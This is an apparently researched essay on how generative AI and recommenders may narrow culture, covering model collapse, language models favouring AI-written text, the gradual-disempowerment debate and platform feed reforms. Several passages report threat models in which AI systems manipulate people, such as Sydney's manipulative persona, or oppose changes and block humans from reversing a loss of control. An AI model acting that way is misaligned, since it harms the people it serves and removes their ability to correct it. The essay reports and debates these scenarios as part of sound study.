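Suppose a model has learned from 100 songs, one of which is a polka, and one in a hundred of the songs it produces is a polka. If it generates 100 new songs, the chance that none of them is a polka is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If that happens, a second model trained only on those songs would have no polkas to learn from or reproduce. Rare styles are the most likely to disappear this way. If the developers also trained the second model on the original 100 songs, its training data would still include the polka.

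The same comparison works for errors that build up gradually. Suppose each generation of a model learns the average length of a song from a new batch, and chance errors in each batch have a variance of V. If developers discard the old data each time, every generation inherits the last one's error and adds its own, so the variance after k generations is

k × V

If they keep every batch, the new one makes up only 1/k of the data, and its error counts for correspondingly less. The variance is then

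V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

After ten generations, the variance is 10V if developers discard the old data but only 1.55V if they keep it. If they keep it, the variance never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times V, however many generations follow. This limit holds even though human songs make up only a tenth of the accumulated data by the tenth generation and a shrinking share after that.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) emphasises that developers can avoid collapse by keeping all their data, even if they cannot tell the human data from the synthetic. This matters because much AI-generated work carries no label. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports a similar pattern in tests, where error levelled off as data accumulated. It disputes an earlier study's conclusion that a fixed stock of real data only delays the decline.

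Other researchers are less optimistic. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists when models train on a mixture of real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on the mixture with one trained on the same amount of real data, and counts it as collapse if the first model remains worse. In the song example, a variance of 1.64V would qualify because it is worse than V. The studies of accumulating data test whether errors keep growing, and in that example they don't. *Position* (2025), a paper on the term's competing meanings, argues that a minimum proportion of real data can be enough to prevent collapse but isn't necessary.

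Adding new human data also helps prevent collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) examines training in which developers collect more real data in every round, and identifies how much weight the new data must receive to prevent collapse. These additions resemble the one-tenth share of fresh work in the toy model.

Keeping human data seems to protect models effectively, but it protects culture less well. These results assume that AI output doesn't affect the human data used as a standard. An archive of songs from before 2022 would help a generator keep reproducing the sound of polkas, but it would not lead anybody to write a new one. If songwriters have come to write like the generator, their latest songs would also do less to correct it, even though humans wrote them.

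Guilbeault and colleagues see a related problem for research. They call AI a mirror of culture when researchers use it to measure what people think and make, and an engine when it produces culture. They argue that the more culture AI produces, the worse it becomes at predicting where culture is heading.

### When AI does the choosing

So far, the loop has included a person who chooses whether to play or skip a song. An assistant that chooses for them could remove that step. *OpenAI and Meta launch social video apps* reports that in 2025 OpenAI added a shopping feature, Instant Checkout, to ChatGPT, along with Pulse, which assembles a personal briefing for the user. So it matters whether AI systems judge AI-made things as people would.

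Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested whether language models favour text written by language models, using 109 products from a shopping site. They showed a model two descriptions of the same product, one written by a human and one by a language model, and asked which it would recommend to a client. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, GPT-4 chose it 88 per cent of the time. Research assistants who compared such pairs chose GPT-4's version 28 per cent of the time.

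The result for scientific papers was less clear. GPT-4 chose papers with GPT-4's summaries 77 per cent of the time, but the research assistants also chose them 60 per cent of the time, so the summaries may have been better. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the models were biased in the product test but leave the question open for papers. They warn that their human sample was small.

They later published a larger version with five models and added 250 films, each represented by a plot summary. Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. In the product test, the models chose AI-written descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. On average across all the pairings in his tables, the models chose the AI-written text about 78 per cent of the time for products, 63 per cent for films and 61 per cent for papers.

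The order of the two texts also typically decided about 40 per cent of cases in the runs where Żatuchin could check. Some models usually chose the first text and others the second. But the researchers had shown every pair in both orders, so this bias would pull the results towards 50 per cent and hide a preference for AI text rather than create one.

Żatuchin mainly tested whether models favour their own writing over that of other models, and found no clear sign that they do. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero, and the test would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more. This is not reassuring for culture, because a shared preference pushes everyone who writes for AI assistants in the same direction, whereas assistants that each preferred their own maker's prose would at least reward different styles.

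AI models' preference for AI-written text may not extend to all kinds of writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI models chose between passages of literary prose by people and by AI. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 49.7 per cent of the time, showing almost no preference. This fell to 39.6 per cent when labels correctly identified the authors, and rose to 62.7 per cent when the labels were swapped. The models were less likely to choose passages labelled as AI-written, so accurate labels could put AI-made items at a disadvantage when an AI assistant does the choosing.

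All this evidence comes from real models making artificial choices. None of it measures what assistants buy for actual customers, who may state a budget, name a brand or return the item. Several of the models Laurito and colleagues tested are also old.

If the preference carries over, it would change what sellers write. In the larger study, human judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36 per cent of the time, while the models chose them 77 to 95 per cent of the time. A small publisher with a well-written blurb could therefore win over most human shoppers but lose most sales that go through assistants. It would then make sense for the publisher to have a language model rewrite the blurb. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a possible "tax" on taking part in the market.

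The publisher might next ask which novels are easiest to summarise in a way that gets AI assistants to choose them. The shop would record each sale as a sign of demand, even though the reader had never compared the book with another. She could dislike it and stop after a chapter, but the shop wouldn't know unless she told someone.

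## How lost judgement could become a lasting loss of human influence

A publisher who rewrites a blurb to suit AI shopping assistants is writing to a standard that no reader set. A single bookshop could quickly change its assistant, but the final claim is that whole societies could drift towards such standards and be unable to return. Most people who defend this claim study AI safety, and they treat culture as one part of a larger argument.

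### Getting what one can measure

An early version of this argument appears in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which compares persuading a voter called Bob to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether he should. Someone trying to persuade Bob can try different messages and keep the ones that work, but no quick test shows whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two tasks, because it can search through a huge number of strategies but needs a measurable result to search for.

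People will therefore give AI systems goals that stand in for what people care about, such as profit in place of the value a company provides, or reported crime in place of safety. At first they notice and correct stand-ins that go wrong. As the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out the corrections by reasoning unaided, so they rely more on trial and error, judging the results by yet another stand-in. Eventually human intentions have little effect on where society goes. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He expects people to grow richer for a while, and thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

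*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives an example that doesn't involve AI. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime was down by 80 per cent, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are best read as an illustration. Engagement is a stand-in for what listeners value, much as reported crime is for actual crime, though Christiano does not discuss art.

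Hendrycks and colleagues describe another route to a similar outcome, which they call enfeeblement. In their account, people hand tasks to AI systems for convenience. Society becomes faster and harder to understand, and the only practical way to cope is to hand over more. People then have little reason to learn anything difficult. Eventually nobody knows how civilisation works, and people depend completely on the machines, like the passengers in the film *WALL-E*. The experiments on individual skill described earlier were far too short to test this.

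### Culture without human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues give culture a much larger part in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They treat it as something that evolves, since people copy some songs, customs and beliefs more than others. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Until now, culture has needed human hosts. People had to make it, remember it and pass it on, so practices that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. This kept culture roughly compatible with human welfare, although nobody planned it.
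2. AI can replace people in all these roles. A printing press copied books, but it did not write them or decide which ones people read.
3. Selection then favours whatever AI systems transmit well, whether or not it is good for people.
4. Culture also evolves faster, because AI systems can produce and test new variants quickly. A harmful one may spread before people have learned to recognise and resist it.
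5. People carry what they have absorbed into how they vote, buy and govern, so their influence over the economy and the state weakens too. Losses there weaken their hold on culture in turn.

A small calculation shows why the first step matters. Suppose a dangerous fasting craze recruits new followers equal to 10 per cent of its membership each year, while 15 per cent of its members fall ill or give up, so it shrinks by 5 per cent a year. If automated accounts then promote it and double recruitment to 20 per cent, it grows by 5 per cent a year and doubles in about 14 years. The craze is as harmful as before, but the harm no longer stops it from spreading, because the accounts can keep recruiting without falling ill.

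Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even if they still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. The songwriter would be relatively disempowered if she had more listeners than today but almost no effect on what kinds of song come next. She would be absolutely disempowered if she had no means of changing a culture that harmed her or that she couldn't follow without AI help.

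Only the absolute case resembles most people's idea of a catastrophe. Clarke notes that a world where people had permanently lost much of their influence could still be better than today's. People who would still call it a catastrophe are comparing it with the future humanity might otherwise have chosen.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told.

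### Why it is hard to stay out

Kulveit and colleagues think several pressures would make it hard for a person who dislikes all this to ignore generated work and buy only what people make. One is price. A café that pays a guitarist every Friday has to compete with one that plays generated music for almost nothing. Another is personalisation, since a generated story can use the reader's town and sense of humour, while a novelist writes one book for everybody.

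Society may also invest less in human skill. If fewer people can earn a living from music, fewer will pay for lessons, and some teachers will find other work. A beginner who still wants to learn from a person will then have to travel further and pay more.

The last pressure is the network effect, in which a thing becomes more valuable as more people use it. Suppose ten friends each watch one of two series, one made by people and one generated by AI. Each would enjoy the human-made series 3 points more, but also gains 1 point for every other friend who watches the same series and can talk about it.

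| Friends watching the human-made series, out of the other nine | Her enjoyment if she watches it | Her enjoyment if she watches the generated one |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | 3 | 9 |

Once fewer than three of the others watch the human-made series, she does better by switching. If all ten switch, each gets 9 points instead of 12, but none of them gains by going back alone. Ten friends could agree to go back together, but this would be much harder for ten million viewers who have never met.

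It is uncertain how strong these pressures will be. On Deezer, at least, the large number of AI-generated tracks has not yet stopped people from releasing other music.

### Did culture ever protect people?

The first step of the argument assumes that the need for human hosts used to keep harmful culture in check. History supports only a weaker version of this claim. People smoked tobacco for centuries, and Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about as long. Harmful practices can survive for a long time if the harm is slow or falls on people with little say.

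One of Clarke's historical cases suggests that the safeguard protected the success of groups rather than the wellbeing of their members. Farming arguably made life worse for thousands of years by bringing epidemics, heavier physical work and a poorer diet, although researchers disagree about some of the evidence on diet. It spread because selection favoured farming communities, which grew larger and could push hunter-gatherers aside.

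Tom Davidson, a critic of the argument, describes the safeguard in these narrower terms in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that culture had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. He also accepts that this limit would disappear if AI made human labour unnecessary, and he finds that worrying. But the limit allowed epidemics and foot-binding, so it never guaranteed welfare, and its loss would remove less protection than the phrase "compatible with human welfare" suggests.

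People's own preferences may be a second safeguard. *Endogenizing Cultural Preferences* (Keskintürk, 2025) discusses a model in which Acerbi and de Courson added individual preferences to a standard account of how people copy one another. Even weak preferences prevailed in the long run, because they always pushed in the same direction while social influence did not. If most people slightly prefer tunes they can sing, singable tunes should keep coming back, whatever the fashion.

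This is a mathematical result, and it also applies to AI systems once they do some of the choosing. Any small but steady bias of theirs would build up for the same reason. The language models in the shopping tests described earlier strongly preferred AI-written product descriptions.

### Can audiences take over as the safeguard?

Davidson's main objection is that AI may come to supply most culture, but people will still decide what is worth paying for if they keep most of the money. He expects them to keep it because they own companies and other assets, and AI could invest on their behalf. He also expects status to provide a correction, because people whose psychological weaknesses AI exploits will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who use culture that helps them flourish. He describes his notes as very rough and says the argument is not conclusive.

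Kulveit replied in the discussion of Davidson's post that economists usually take people's preferences as given, but culture largely determines those preferences. Whoever produces nearly all of a culture therefore has great influence over what buyers want. As an example, he says that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan can influence Elon Musk's thinking, although their owners have less than a ten-millionth of his wealth. He also doubts that people's wealth is as secure as Davidson assumes, since property rights depend on a state that enforces them.

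Davidson replied that Musk remains exceptionally productive, and that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. Another participant asked why people already produce clickbait if ownership is enough to prevent it. The owners may be shareholders in companies that compete for clicks, and those companies can produce clickbait even if none of the shareholders wants it.

The discussion includes a more hopeful argument, based on the court of Louis XVI. The courtiers read Voltaire even though he was hostile to them, because no writer on their own side was nearly as witty. With advanced AI, wit would no longer be scarce. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1 per cent of AI-made content, and groups that favour handing power to AI paid for the rest, both could produce work about as engaging as possible. People would then be free to choose the side they found more appealing.

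That works if readers see both. If a feed drew on everything equally, one item in a hundred would come from the first group, but a ranker could raise or lower that share. So the hopeful argument depends on who controls selection as well as who controls production.

Whether audiences want human-made work enough to protect it is partly an empirical question. Many people in the Deezer survey disliked the idea of fully generated tracks, but listeners can seldom act on that dislike without labels. Even reliable labels would protect human-made work only where people care about its origin for its own sake. Someone who objects to AI music because she expects it to be dull may stop objecting if she hears some she enjoys.

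### What AI persuasion adds

In experiments, language models have persuaded people as well as humans did, and sometimes better. This supports the fear that AI could reshape demand.

But an AI can persuade people without overriding their judgement. Suppose an AI asks people to give to a charity. A donor may give because the AI found a good reason that a human canvasser missed, and she may be glad of it a year later, or she may give because the AI found the moment when she was least able to refuse. The gift is the same size either way. Christiano drew this distinction between winning Bob's vote and helping Bob decide, and a measure of persuasion captures only the first. Evidence that an AI overrode people's judgement would have to include what they thought after they had learned how it chose its arguments and had heard the other side.

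Culture also tends to change people without anyone making a request. Customers hear a song in a café without being asked for anything, whereas a canvasser asks for something that a donor can refuse. Skill in argument therefore affects how people vote and give more directly than what they come to enjoy. It could still matter for culture if assistants became the main source of advice on what to read. In that case, the same system might choose a book, argue for it and sell it.

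### AI systems or their owners

If ordinary people lose influence, somebody or something else must gain it. Davidson thinks the most likely winners are a small number of people who own capital, run companies or hold office. He cannot see why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control too, since they could ask reliable AI advisers where events were heading. He guesses that if researchers make AI reliably serve its users, a future in which everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by unreliable AI.

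Kulveit argues that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it, so he rejects the idea of a few dozen people in control. British officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early monarchs decided much of what to collect and could spend it, but the present king has very little say. Kulveit expects AI systems in government to serve the institution in the same way, with human leaders approving what they are given.

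Another participant in the discussion objected that kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. If that is the right comparison, a loss of human control would involve open conflict, and people would notice it.

Another of the paper's authors replied that leaders might not always want to prevent the loss. A leader might accept a century of wealth and power even if his AI systems would have full control of his domain afterwards. Each leader who took such a deal would put pressure on rivals to do the same.

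Davidson's account fits today's cultural platforms better. At X, for example, people at the company set the weights in the ranking formula and decide when to change them. Users have lost influence mostly to companies, and no AI system has demonstrably held influence against its owner's wishes.

Platform owners could lose control of how their platforms rank music without any AI rebelling. An owner might decide the ranking was bad for listeners and try to replace it, but users might move to a rival within weeks and investors might demand the old one back. He would still own the platform, but competition would determine how it ranked music. A listener's experience may be much the same whether a company or a process nobody controls chooses her music, but she can do much more about a company's choices, because legislators can question its chief executive and courts can fine it.

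### Why the loss might be permanent

Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could make the loss of human influence in Christiano's scenario lasting. Short-term incentives, captured regulators and uncertainty about whether anything is wrong could delay a correction. Dependency and active opposition could then make it impossible. Most of Clarke's examples come from climate change, the spread of farming and the British colonisation of New Zealand. The last column below applies the mechanisms to culture, which Clarke does not discuss at length.

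| Mechanism | Historical example | A possible case in culture |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Māori tribes sold land for guns because tribes without guns faced devastation | A record label that refuses AI tools releases less and loses its place |
| Regulatory capture | Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the EU from 2010 onwards | Platforms lobby against rules on ranking |
| Real uncertainty | Trade with the British at first made the Māori better off | Plays and reported satisfaction rise, so critics sound merely nostalgic |
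| Dependency and lost skills | Farming communities grew too large to live by hunting and forgot how to | Music schools close, and film crews no longer exist |
| Opposition | The British, once established, turned to confiscation and war | AI systems trained for engagement steer people away from changes that would reduce it |

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, thought dependency and opposition mattered most. Christiano gave a similar explanation on the podcast AXRP in 2021. He said that once AI systems do nearly everything, people have no other options, and the systems could stop any attempt to reverse the change.

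The historical cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because Clarke chose ones in which the loss lasted. He recommends looking for cases where the same mechanisms were present but people recovered. The response to ozone depletion may be one. Companies that made ozone-depleting chemicals had money at stake and disputed the science, but governments still agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out.

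Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought a world in which people had lost only some of their control would be unstable. People with fairly reliable AI would use it to build better AI and to reverse things like manipulation by click-maximising feeds, while people who could no longer reverse such things would soon lose almost all control. Christiano conceded that the period he had described could be brief, but said he had focused on it because it was the last time people could still act. He also wrote that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the failure he described was not the outcome he thought most likely.

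Davidson argues that a sudden seizure of power might leave no time to respond, whereas people could watch a gradual loss unfold and deal with it then, with much better tools. This is a good reason to put off some problems. The argument is less convincing when the loss weakens people's ability to recognise it, and it assumes that somebody will be ready to act.

Kulveit responds to such hopes by arguing that people tend to rely on whichever part of society they aren't discussing. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), he accepts that states can regulate economies, culture can influence states and economic power can shape culture. But if all three come to rely less on people, each is less able to repair the others. Davidson asks instead why these three systems, which now support human influence, wouldn't keep one another in good order. Neither has shown whether the systems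 would repair or weaken one another, and the answer could differ between countries.

Lost cultural skills seem to be recoverable more often than Clarke's list suggests. In the twentieth century, musicians worked out how to play baroque music in its original style from surviving instruments and old textbooks. Hebrew became an everyday spoken language again after many centuries of use mainly in prayer and writing. Both revivals depended on good records and on people who wanted something that the culture around them did not offer. A society that has lost such skills could still fail to recover them, even with full archives, if nobody wanted to or if those who did could not reach anyone else.

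### Does the loss begin with culture?

In *Memetic Capture*, a machine-learning workshop paper, Sahoo (2026) argues that the loss of human influence starts with culture. People notice when they can't find work or their votes stop counting, but they may not notice a change in culture, because culture shapes what they want and so how they would judge the change. Sahoo describes a spiral in which a distorted culture distorts politics, which leads to poor economic regulation and faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further.

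He uses "memetic capture" for a process in which AI displaces people from producing, selecting, passing on and arguing about culture, until culture no longer serves them and they can't tell. People develop their values partly by talking to friends, teachers and opponents. His most original addition is that people could lose this source of correction if AI companions take over those roles, even if human artists still make every song and film.

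The evidence does not show that culture comes first. Sahoo writes that recommenders have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but he cites an essay and a book from 2014, which could not have covered the following decade. The field experiment on X's feed described earlier is more direct evidence, and it found only slight shifts in some political opinions.

His other main example is Sydney, a volatile and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its replies, journalists wrote about them, and those texts could then enter the training data of later models. Sahoo reports that people could prompt models from other companies into similar behaviour. This is a plausible example of a pattern passing from one AI system to others through public writing. But people chose to share the replies because they found Sydney alarming or funny, and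 most recognised at once that something was wrong. The case made headlines around the world, so it is poor evidence for a kind of loss that keeps people from noticing it.

People who take the wider argument seriously also disagree about the order of events. Davidson read *Gradual Disempowerment* as starting with the economy, with people losing their wages and then their influence over culture and the state. One of its authors replied that the most worrying version involves ideas, particularly the idea that it is good to give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson accepted that such ideas could spread before people lost their economic power, but he thought ordinary business competition would drive them. In his view, companies first have a reason to hand work to AI, and people then adopt beliefs that make it seem right.

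Sahoo has a good argument that a cultural loss could go further than an economic one before anybody objected. Whether it would start earlier is a separate question. His theory also risks being impossible to disprove, because if contentment can be a symptom of capture, both happy and unhappy listeners count as evidence for it. Testing it requires evidence that doesn't depend on how people feel.

### Telling a lasting loss from a change of taste

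Sahoo proposes four measures, each running from 0 to 1. They cover the share of people's attention that goes to human-made work, the share of selection under meaningful human oversight, the share of social time that people spend with other people, and the variety of AI-made work. The last is

diversity index = min(1, variety of AI-made work ÷ variety of human-made work)

Sahoo measures variety by Shannon entropy, which equals log₂ k when a culture has k equally common styles. If people work in eight equally common styles and AI in four, the entropies are 3 and 2, and the index is 2/3, or about 0.67. If human artists then abandon four of their styles, both entropies are 2 and the index rises to a perfect score of 1, even though the culture has become narrower. Sahoo recognises that the human baseline could shrink and says regulators would have to adjust for it.

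The other three measures avoid this fault, but they can't separate a loss of agency from a change of taste. People might freely decide that they like generated music, just as most people chose cars over horses. Few people can ride today, but anyone who wants to learn can find a stable, a teacher and a horse. Researchers could distinguish a lasting loss by what happens when people try to go back, which they could observe in several ways.

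| What to observe | With an ordinary change of taste | With a lasting loss of agency |
|---|---|---|
| People use a large catalogue without recommendations for several months | Many find new favourites and can say why they like them | Most replay what they know or give up |
| Most users say they want something different | What they watch and hear changes within a few years | The gap between their wishes and their habits persists or grows |
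| New styles appear | Some spread among people before any ranker promotes them | Only styles that software already favours ever spread |
| Beginners want to learn a craft without AI | They can find teachers, peers and an audience | They can find recordings but nobody to learn from or play to |
| A platform's owner tries to change what it promotes | The change lasts, and users adjust | Competition forces the owner to reverse it each time |

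None of these tests would be decisive alone. A person may give up on a catalogue because it is badly organised, and an owner may reverse a change because it was a bad one. The second test also needs care, because people often say they want documentaries and then watch comedies, and they did so long before streaming. A gap between what people say they want and what they watch would be stronger evidence if it grew after a platform changed its ranking, but not on a similar platform that kept its ranking the same.

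Several of the tests need records from before the change. A researcher in 2040 could measure how well young listeners explore a catalogue without help. To tell whether they had lost any of that ability, she would need results from the same test given to listeners their age in the 2020s, or a comparison with people in places where generators and recommenders arrived late, if any such places were left.

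## Ways to keep human judgement in making and choosing

Tests for a lasting loss of human judgement would take years, but platforms, lawmakers and toolmakers can act sooner. Some are already changing how software ranks content, giving users more control over their feeds, restricting AI-made work or redesigning writing tools.

### Changing what the ranking rewards

A platform can use survey answers as well as behaviour to rank what it recommends. It asks a sample of users whether a video was worth their time, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and adds the prediction to the video's ranking score. In the earlier example of two songs, a prediction like this changed which one the app played. But few users answer surveys, those who do may differ from the rest, and people who answer seconds after watching have had little time to reflect.

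When Milli and colleagues re-sorted Twitter users' tweets by what the users said they wanted, the feeds became less angry but held fewer tweets from political opponents. Readers lost little if most of the tweets they turned down were insults, but the feed became less informative if many were fair arguments they would rather not hear. A platform can't tell which happened by asking only "do you want more like this?" It could also ask whether a post taught the reader anything, but it would then have to decide how much each answer should count.

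Carroll and colleagues tested in simulation a penalty on changes in users' tastes. Such a penalty could block a recommender that was helping someone learn to like opera. They also suggest flagging large changes for investigation before release, which seems safer for now.

Calibration aims at something more modest, which is to reflect the full range of a person's interests. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, trace the term to a 2018 paper by Steck. In Steck's example, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get a list that is about 70 per cent romance and 30 per cent action. An ordinary recommender may offer her only romances, because each one is a slightly safer guess. A calibrated one typically takes the 100 or so best candidates and looks for the list with the highest value of

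(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × gap

Relevance is the sum of the films' predicted scores, the gap measures how far the list's mix of genres departs from her history, and λ sets how much the gap matters. Suppose every romance scores 0.6 for her and every action film 0.5. A list of ten romances has a relevance of 6.0, while a list of seven romances and three action films has a relevance of 5.7. If the gap is the share of the list that would have to change genre to match her history, it is 0.3 for the first list and 0 for the second. The mixed list scores higher overall whenever λ is above 0.5.

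Someone has to choose λ, and the method relies on her history being a good guide. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that old interests may no longer matter, and that calibration can reduce variety for a person who has only watched one kind of film. If a recommender has already narrowed what she watches, calibration will preserve that limited range.

### Making room for the unfamiliar

A platform can also deliberately promote new things. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six ways to do this on YouTube Music's home page. Each test ran for two weeks and reached millions of visitors a day. The first three columns of results show changes in engagement, and a dash means no statistically significant change.

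| Change to the recommender | Releases in their first day | Releases in their first week | Music new to the listener | Variety of artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of recent releases | – | – | – | – |
| Spread the page across release dates | – | – | – | −1.17% |
| Give recent days more weight in training | – | – | +0.91% | −0.27% |
| Correct for a song's position on the page | – | −3.39% | +4.70% | +0.79% |
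| Raise the scores of songs the model is unsure about | +7.75% | +3.30% | – | −0.95% |
| Give uncertain examples more weight in training | +4.33% | – | −1.46% | +0.17% |

Raising the scores of recent releases is the simplest method and the one Ranganathan and colleagues think most teams try first. Doing so put many more new songs on the home page for a few days, but then the number fell sharply and settled back to normal. Listeners had not clicked on the extra songs often enough, so the ranking model learned to score them lower, and other parts of the system demoted them for taking up too much space.

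Correcting for position worked better for music the listener had never played. People click on a song partly because it is at the top of the page, and the top places usually go to familiar songs. During training, a separate part of the model estimated how much of each click was due to position, and the engineers removed that part when the model ranked songs for users. The least-shown fifth of items then appeared 9.2 per cent more often. But new releases did worse, because those by famous artists had benefited from the same bias.

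The largest gain for new releases, 7.75 per cent, came when the recommender raised the scores of songs it was unsure about. But adding the part of the model that estimates uncertainty, without using its estimates for ranking, raised first-day engagement by 5.32 per cent, which Ranganathan and colleagues can't fully explain. Raising the scores may therefore account for only a small part of the gain.

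"More new music" can mean a star's latest single or a forty-year-old record the listener has never heard, and a change that helps one may harm the other. Encouragingly, none of the six changes tested reduced overall engagement with the home page by more than 0.4 per cent. However, all the researchers worked for Google. The tests also lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show whether anyone's taste became broader.

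### When a remedy becomes training data

In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For eight days, the platform raised these videos' recommendation scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, and stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had the ordinary feed.

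The campaign backfired. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, although only 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder. The effect on total use faded after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little data on whether they would watch it. Those users' responses to the reminders supplied that data, and the recommender changed their feeds. In relative terms, games' share of recommendations over the next eight weeks was 3.9 per cent larger than in the comparison group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4 per cent smaller.

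The experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, because the platform assigned users at random. Why it did so is less certain, since Luo and colleagues infer the reason from how the feeds changed. Users also played a larger share of the videos they were shown in almost every category, perhaps because the recommendations fitted them better or because the campaign changed the users themselves. The effect, which Luo and colleagues call unusually large, is also surprising for a single short video.

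They describe the result as a better match between users and content. The match was better judged by engagement, but engagement doesn't measure whether people were glad they stayed up.

The sleep campaign and the boost for new songs failed in opposite ways because the recommender learns from how users respond to a remedy. If people ignore what a platform promotes, the software learns to cancel out the promotion, and if they like it, the software learns to supply more of the same, regardless of the promotion's purpose. A platform could try to keep these responses out of the training data. It should also follow a comparison group for months and measure what it wanted to change, which for the sleep campaign was sleep.

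### Giving users control of the feed

Users can avoid some of these problems by choosing how their feed works. The EU's Digital Services Act gives them a limited right to do so. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means predicting things about a person from their data. Article 27 requires platforms to make such choices easy to reach from the feed itself.

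An option to turn off profiling is of little use if people can't easily find it or keep it on. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that Meta's chronological feed was hard to find and that the setting reset when the user closed the app. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember each user's choice. According to Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that moving to another part of the app is not a decision to go back to profiling, and that asking people to choose again every time leads to "choice fatigue".

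Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026, but about 4 per cent of them still had the old version in mid-March. That month an appeal court upheld the order requiring Meta to offer chronological feeds and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros. Meta said it was confident it complied with the DSA, according to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*. By August, Meta seemed to be following the order, though it had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). The order applies only in the Netherlands.

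Other platforms may satisfy the law in ways that discourage people from switching off profiling. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, has complained that people who do so on YouTube get a blank screen and lose their watch history. The European Data Protection Board (2025) says that platforms should present both options equally and stop building a profile of users while they have profiling switched off. But *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the audits required by the DSA, found that auditors checked whether the controls existed and overlooked how people experience them.

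Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people use the non-profiling option. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into how often users switch to it. Figures for other controls are discouraging. *Measuring Risk* (2026), by KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, uses documents from US lawsuits to show that 99 per cent of teenagers did not use an optional reminder to take a break, as Meta had predicted, and that new screen-time tools cut use by no more than 5 per cent. It also reports that neither Meta nor TikTok publishes the data needed to tell whether such features work. KGI's *Measuring Risk II* (2026) found that Snap doesn't say how many families use its main parental control.

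A prominent switch may get more use. In the experiment on X described earlier, 24 per cent of participants were already using the chronological feed, which X offers in a tab beside the ranked one. The participants were volunteers, so the share among all users could be different, but the figure suggests that some controls go unused because platforms hide them or make them tiresome. Even an option that few people use has some value, because it lets people leave the ranked feed when they notice a bad result. It is less valuable if, as on X, the accounts they follow still reflect the algorithm's earlier choices.

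Some users may have tried a feed without ranking and disliked it. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Australian journalists that without ranking, engagement can fall by as much as 50 per cent and satisfaction drops sharply (The Next Web, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He spoke while Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Lower engagement doesn't prove that users are worse off, since they may have cut out visits they regretted. His claim about satisfaction is a better argument, although it comes from the company. *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* (DSA Observatory, 2024) also expresses doubt that a completely non-personalised feed is much use.

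Users might prefer a personalised feed that they can adjust. In October 2025, Instagram began testing Your Algorithm, which shows people a list of topics Instagram has inferred they like and lets them change it. Instagram extended the feature to the main feed in 2026. Social Media Today called it a significant update but added, "People won't use it, of course". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, seems to see the problem that the feature addresses. He writes in a post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* that as software gets better at predicting what people want, "our sense of agency gets smaller".

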